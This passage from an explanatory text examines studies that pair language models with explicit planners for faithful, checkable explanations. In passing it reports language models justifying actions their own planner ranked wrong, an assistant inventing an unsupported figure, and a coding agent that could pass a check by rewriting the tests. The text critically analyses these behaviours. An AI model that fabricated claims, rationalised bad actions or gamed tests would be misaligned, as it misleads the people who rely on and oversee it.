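Finally, investigators need access to the model. With a closed model, an outsider can usually change the prompt but can't continue from a chosen sentence of the full chain of thought, because the provider doesn't show the full chain. Access can also be short. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days for the inquiry they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent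 root-cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. It also wants them to have complete transcripts or the original environments, since a model alone isn't enough to recreate the situation in which it acted.

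## A language model in front of a planner: conversation backed by an explicit model

Re-running a language-model agent hundreds of times is a slow way to find out why it acted. A planner can generate an explanation from its planning model, but the user has to phrase the question in the planner's terms, such as a drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2. Several research groups now use a language model to translate between the user and the planner, which still does the planning.

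Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. They argue that language models can't reliably solve complex planning problems alone, though one study they cite for this is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A better reason to keep the planner is that its answers follow from a written model that somebody can check.

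### One question through the system

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so no plan achieves both goals. The current plan includes the match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

A language model first sorts the question into one of six types. Here the type is "how can this goal be satisfied?", and the goal is "cook dinner". The interface shows the parent this reading before the answer.

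A program built on a conventional planner performs the next step, without a language model. It finds the minimal conflicts, as it would for the robot that couldn't go to A first and still reach B in time. Here the only conflict is {dinner, match}. (The paper prints it as two sets of one goal each, which would mean that neither goal was possible even alone.) The program also finds the corrections, the minimal sets of goals to give up so that a plan can achieve all the others. These are {dinner} and {match}. Since the parent wants to cook, the program discards {dinner} and returns {match}.

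Finally, a language model puts this result into words: "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

If the parent had asked "Can I cook dinner?", the formal answer would have been no. Fouilhé and colleagues take "can" to mean "without giving up anything already in the plan", because human planners answered such questions that way. If the language model confuses the two question types, the parent gets a refusal instead of useful advice, even though the conflict is the same.

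Another component translates new wishes into logic. The paper's formula for "never bring kids shopping" requires that the child never be at the store. It would also forbid a trip there with a grandparent, which the parent may not have meant to rule out.

### Chat compared with fixed templates

To test the system, Fouilhé and colleagues had 131 people plan a family's day. The task had 19 goals worth one to three points each, with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 corrections. Participants chose which goals to enforce, and the planner searched for a plan that achieved them. Participants had 15 minutes, and their bonus depended on the highest point total they reached. Neither the planner nor the language model had the point values, so neither could give participants the best selection.

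One group typed questions or clicked on suggestions written by a language model. The other chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers in fixed sentences.

| | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Best total (maximum 27) | 20.8 ± 4.3 | 20.5 ± 4.4 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Minutes taken | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The two groups did about equally well. The chat group asked half as many questions as the template group, but one chat question could trigger several computations, and their questions were equivalent to 41.7 template questions on average. The system often suggested asking whether any other goals could be added to the current ones, which checks every remaining goal at once. A button for that question might have helped the template group just as much, without a language model.

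Participants rated the chat higher on average than the templates on every question, and the difference was significant for the two questions about how helpful the explanations were. In the chat group, participants who asked more questions also reached higher totals (r = 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. More motivated participants may both ask more questions and score higher, although we would then expect the same pattern with templates.

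Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. Fouilhé and colleagues see the longer ones as evidence that people often need to follow up. However, they instructed the language model to draw users into conversation and allowed it to suggest further questions, which may account for some of the length.

The researchers also fixed the goals in advance and switched off the component that translates new wishes, so that everyone solved the same problem. The study therefore doesn't test what happens when a user raises an unanticipated goal, where free conversation should have its greatest advantage over a list of questions.

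### Guessing where the user's model differs

Conflict explanations don't account for what the user believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out what the user of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm believes. The arm helps people with motor impairments.

Their program doesn't need an estimate of the user's whole model, because the question itself gives away the relevant part. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that there is a cup and that the robot can grasp it. The program compares these beliefs with the robot's model in four steps:

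1. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object.
2. It checks whether the robot can perform the action after all.
3. It checks whether the robot has located such an object nearby.
4. It looks for a missing precondition. If it finds none, it concludes that nobody has taught the robot this action.

The language model matches phrases such as "greenish cup" to entries in the robot's database such as "green_mug". If the robot knows about green mugs but hasn't located one, the third step fails and the robot tells the user.

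This is a looser form of model reconciliation than the search for edits that make a plan optimal. The robot performs one action at a time under the user's guidance, so it only has to explain why an action isn't available, rather than justify a long plan.

Besch and colleagues tested the program on recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained all 13 cases of a missing object, but only 78.8% of the runs on 11 cases of a missing precondition. Some failures came from odd names in the database, such as "ikea_bagganas", the kitchen cabinet's product name, which the language model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the figure to 92.4%. A model that received the camera image but not the robot's models did considerably worse.

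One of the researchers and the language model that had written the answers both judged them, and their judgments agreed closely. The experimenters gave the commands in the trials with the real robot. We don't yet know whether the explanations help the robot's intended users.

### Adapting the wording to the reader

Two people who need the same facts may want them in different words. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, which chooses an explanation's level of detail, tone and format before a language model writes it. It keeps a running estimate of the user's attention and understanding, and picks the style that users of that type seem most likely to accept.

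It estimates the chance that users will accept a style as

r = (acceptances + 1) / (acceptances + rejections + 2).

In one scenario, AI experts have accepted explanations in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, so r = 30/39 ≈ 0.77. After more feedback, the counts rise to 34 and 57, and r falls to 35/93 ≈ 0.38. COMPASS then switches to a step-by-step list. When an expert comes back at the end of a long day, COMPASS predicts low attention and switches to a few short bullet points.

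The user study tested a simpler case. Each of 32 participants read an explanation, said what detail, tone and format they would prefer, and then read a second version written to match. Doing this for a construction project and a farming task gave 192 pairs of ratings. The second rating was higher in 85 pairs, lower in 53 and the same in 54. So even when people had just stated their preferences, more than half of the ratings didn't improve. A program that has to guess those preferences will probably do worse. COMPASS also depends on a separate program to measure attention, and the researchers didn't build one.

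The language model didn't always produce the requested style either. Of the 19 people who saw a construction explanation meant to be highly detailed, 12 described it as a summary.

Adapting the style of an explanation doesn't change the facts in principle, but a shorter explanation has to omit some of them. If users accept a summary because it leaves out a weakness of the plan, COMPASS will treat this as a success and write more summaries. This is a mild form of a problem that Sreedharan and colleagues warned about in their book, that a system can learn to give whatever explanations people like.

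### Errors in reading the question and wording the answer

A system like this can misread the question, use an incorrect planning model, or misstate the result. Researchers have mainly measured the first and last of these errors.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the chat group's questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification, or to an answer based on earlier results when the question needed a new computation. The error rate may be higher for questions in people's own words, because about 62% of the group's questions were the system's own suggestions, which should be easy to classify. If the sample had the same mix and all nine errors were among the other 38 questions, the model would have misinterpreted 24% of those. The study used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a newer one would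 probably do better.

They didn't measure whether the final wording matched the computed conflicts. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) measured this for a different system in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*. Their planner chooses a route for a rover that must drill at three sites on the Moon and reach its exit point within 24 hours. A language model answers questions about the route and can run the planner again under new conditions, such as a later start.

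They wrote 115 questions that scientists might ask and gave them to four versions of the assistant, all based on GPT-5.4. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked each factual claim against the planner's output.

| What the assistant had | Claims supported | Expected tool calls made |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% | – |
| Instructions as well | 56.1% | – |
| Instructions and planning tools | 72.6% | 20.9% |
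| Instructions, tools, documents and data | 90.9% | 46.8% |

Access to the planner and its data made a large difference. But if an answer contains five claims and each has a 90.9% chance of being supported, all five will be supported only about 62% of the time. The last column is a strict measure of how well the assistant understood the question, because it requires every tool and setting an expert would have used, and the assistant could sometimes reach a correct answer with different ones.

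The errors can be hard to spot. When asked how much time the plan left to spare, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Opus 4.8, in the same role, added that one part of the route contributed 1.4 hours of this, a figure that no tool had produced. GPT-5.4 judged only 65.3% of Opus's claims to be supported, but this percentage is unreliable because GPT-5.4's judgments matched human labels only half the time, no better than chance. Opus's own judgments matched 87.8% of the human labels.

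The assistant was most consistent when it looked up a number or ran the planner. It was less consistent on questions that call for an explanation, such as "why does the path do this?" When asked how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty only breaks ties, depending on how the question was phrased.

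A template avoids this kind of error because it inserts the computed result into a fixed sentence. For important answers, the interface could show that sentence next to the language model's version.

### Writing the planning model from a description

All of these systems need someone to write the planning model first. A language model could save much of this work if it could turn an ordinary description of a task into a model that a planner accepts.

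Vázquez and colleagues tried this with 20 variants of each of their two tasks. Three language models received an example of the planner's input format and wrote an input file for each variant. The planner could read every file, and it found a plan for every farming file. The construction files gave very different results:

| Language model | Construction files that led to a plan |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20 of 20 |
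| GPT-5 | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 20 |

Vázquez and colleagues blame the failures on incomplete descriptions. In one variant, for example, none of the workers or robots could do the finishing work. The researchers inspected the files and report that the files contained all the relevant information from the descriptions.

That explanation makes DeepSeek's perfect score look suspicious. If nobody can do a required job, no valid plan exists, and the planner should fail when given an accurate file. If the three language models worked from the same descriptions, as the set-up suggests, DeepSeek's files probably described easier tasks than the ones it was given, perhaps because it filled the gaps with plausible details. The other two models may have written more accurate files, even though they were counted as failing.

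A test that counts plans can't settle this, because many mistakes make a planning problem easier. Suppose a language model writes the planning model for the delivery robot and forgets that crossing the courtyard requires an open gate. The file is valid, and the planner returns the courtyard plan at a cost of 4, even when the gate is shut. If the language model had added a false requirement, such as a key for the corridor, the planner might have found no plan when the gate was shut, and someone would have investigated. Forgotten preconditions are therefore more likely to go unnoticed than invented ones.

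An engineer can catch such mistakes by checking the model against cases with known answers. She could test whether the courtyard plan is invalid when the gate is shut, and whether the corridor plan still works, but she has to think of the gate first. If the task has a simulator, a program can look for missing preconditions by trying actions in many states, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

Kumar and Rana's proposal, in which a language model writes out the actions and constraints before it plans, has the same weakness. They acknowledge that an error in the written model directly affects the plan. They also allow the model to be in ordinary language, since a strict format would make the method less flexible. A person can read such a model and object to it, but a planner can't use it without another translation, which could introduce more errors.

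### Faithful explanations of a wrong model

One objection to putting a planner behind the conversation is that a faithful explanation can still be false, as when the delivery robot's broken sensor reported an open gate as shut. A planning model that lacks a precondition can mislead people in the same way.

The objection is right, but a faithful explanation of a wrong model can help someone find the mistake. Besch and colleagues built their system around this possibility. If the assistive robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed. The robot then corrects its model and offers the action again. If an object is missing from its model, the robot first searches its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If it has an object's state wrong, such as believing an open microwave is closed, it accepts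 the user's correction without checking. A mistaken user can therefore introduce an error into the model, as with the commander who vetoed a correct edit.

This works only if the explanation includes the fact that is wrong. Suppose a neighbour could drive the children, but whoever wrote the planning model assumed that only the parent can. If the answer were "because nobody else can drive", the parent might think of the neighbour. "You'd need to cancel the sports match" mentions only a goal, so the parent could easily accept it and cancel the match.

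The user's information also has to be more accurate than the model's. Someone sitting in front of a drawer can see whether it is open, but a scientist asking about the battery of a rover on the Moon cannot check it directly and has to rely on other instruments.

A correct record of an agent's beliefs isn't enough to prevent misleading explanations either. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026), three language models explained the actions of a program that managed electricity generation and kept an explicit estimate of demand. When the program's action was wrong according to its own planner's ranking, the models still justified it in 16, 16 and 19 of 20 cases.

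This rate may not apply elsewhere. The researchers didn't record how they selected the cases, they used old language models such as GPT-4o, and the prompt asked why the program had acted, which presupposes a good reason. But users ask the same kind of question, so the result is still a reason for caution.

It also shows why the division of labour matters. The language models that explained the electricity program received its beliefs and its action, but had to work out the reason themselves. In the system by Fouilhé and colleagues, a program computes the reason and the language model only puts it into words. Raval and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which the explanation must compare the chosen action with the next-best one, but they haven't tested it. If a planner supplied that comparison, the language model could defend the worse action only by contradicting the planner's numbers.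 This could still happen, since the rover assistant invented a figure.

These explanations are faithful because the planner makes the plan. They don't make a language-model agent's own actions explainable, because a planning model written afterwards for a coding agent, for example, would describe the task without showing how the agent chose its actions.

### Where an explicit model is affordable

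Writing a planning model is worthwhile when a small set of actions recurs often and people already know the rules. Delivery rounds, warehouses, nurses' shifts and construction schedules are examples, and in many of these settings somebody has to write down the rules anyway. The lunar rover is harder to model because its speed varies with the direction of the sun and with chance, but a space mission can pay for a simulator.

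Even a modest model takes computing time and upkeep. Fouilhé and colleagues computed all the conflicts among their 19 goals beforehand so that users wouldn't have to wait. Users of the assistive robot can correct a fact about the scene, but teaching the robot a new kind of object or action often takes an expert.

Parts of a coding agent's work would also suit an explicit model. For example, releasing a new version of an application might require that all tests pass and that a manager has approved it. A program that enforces these preconditions can truthfully answer "why wasn't it released?" by naming the one that wasn't met, such as the manager's approval. The same would work for deleting files, sending messages and making payments. These actions are a small share of an agent's tool calls, but they include many of the hardest to undo.

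Nobody has shown how to write such a model for repairing a function. The number of possible edits is practically unlimited, and the effect of each depends on what the rest of the code does. The goal is also hard to state as a set of facts. "All tests pass" is easy to check, but an agent can satisfy it by rewriting the tests, so a programmer who wants to rule that out has to define a proper repair. Finding out why sales fell and improving a report present the same difficulty, because neither task comes with a list of facts that must be true when it is done.
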